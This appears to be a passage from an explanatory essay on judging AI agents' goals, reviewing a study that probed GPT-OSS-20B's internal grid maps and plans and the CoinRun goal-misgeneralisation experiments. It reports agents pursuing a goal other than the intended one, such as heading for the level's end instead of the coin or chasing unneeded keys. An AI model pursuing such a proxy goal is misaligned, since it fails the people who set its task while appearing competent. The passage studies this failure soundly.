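We can also learn why an agent falls short by looking for its beliefs and plans in its internal activity. If the student's drawing of the route puts the care home on the wrong side of the river, her aunt can see why she keeps crossing the bridge. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this drawing inside GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

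The model had to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The researchers gave it the whole grid as text, and it chose one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floors to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on accidental features of a layout.

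The researchers then trained a probe to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler kind of probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time. The first probe placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but was worse at finding walls.

Next, they compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe had read. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on this map, ranging from 37.4 to 88.4 per cent across grid sizes and wall densities. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

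This evidence is promising but weaker than it sounds. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of the model's moves were best on the real grid, but only 82.5 per cent were best on the decoded map. Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, so the probe must often have decoded the model's representation incorrectly. Because the model had only four directions to choose from, some of its mistakes would also match a faulty map by luck. The fit improved when the researchers considered several likely positions for the model and the goal, but a looser standard would match more moves anyway.

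Another probe looked for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its earlier predictions. Just before the model gave its answer, the probe got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Its best result for five moves in a row was 7.3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing, and came from activity before the model began to reason. After reasoning, the next move was easier to read, but the overall map and plans of five moves or more were harder to read.

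A decoded plan shows that a model's activity contains information about what it will do, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. To test that, the researchers copied in activity from another run, in which the model or the goal was in a different place, and checked whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer (one of the stages through which a model processes its input) never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers always changed it, but that is close to giving the model the grid from the other run. The information may be spread over many layers, and the researchers leave open whether the model uses it.

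A plan also doesn't show whether the agent's goal expresses a value. In this experiment, for example, the researchers had assigned the goal. If the probe finds no plan, the model may still have one, because the probe may be too simple or applied in the wrong place.

### Competent pursuit of another goal

In one of Arghal and colleagues' tests, the model seemed to be drawn to a key even when it had no use for it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs. It then reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent without a key.

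The researchers suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the goal in its instructions. The instructions also explained in detail how keys open doors, which may have made the model more inclined to pursue keys.

An agent can be much more competent than this and still pursue something other than what an observer has in mind. The observer then credits the agent with a goal it doesn't have, which is the opposite of overlooking a blocked goal. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game where a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level,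 next to a wall.

The agents trained on game levels where a coin was always at the end, and they became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and carried on to the end. They could still dodge enemies and cross the level, so they hadn't lost their skills. They had learned to head for the end instead of the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

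Removing impediments would not have exposed the error, because nothing kept the agents from the coin during training. Their success was equally consistent with pursuing the coin and with pursuing the end of the level. The measure that Everitt and colleagues later proposed would have given a competent agent the same high score for both goals. To tell the goals apart, the experimenters had to put the coin somewhere other than the end of the level.

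The aunt can do the same. Suppose the student, once she has a car, visits her grandmother every Saturday at the care home, which also serves good cake and has a piano she likes to play. If the grandmother spends a Saturday at a cousin's house and the student knows it, the aunt can see where the student goes. If she goes to the cousin's house, she probably cares about her grandmother's company. If she goes to the care home, the cake or the piano better explains her earlier visits.

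In the original experiments, agents also missed the coin less often if its position had varied more during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced this result and found that modest variety could be enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) shows why beating a baseline slightly is weak evidence that an agent has the intended goal. A normally trained agent outperformed the baseline by 3.63 per cent when the coin moved. It may have learned only to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would help it reach a coin whether or not it was looking for one. The earlier study used a different baseline, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

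The same paper describes another agent, ACE, that kept learning on the levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information from them. It reportedly generalised to the coin. But because ACE was still learning, this doesn't show whether it was already pursuing the coin at the end of its original training or started to only once the coin and the end of the level were in different places.
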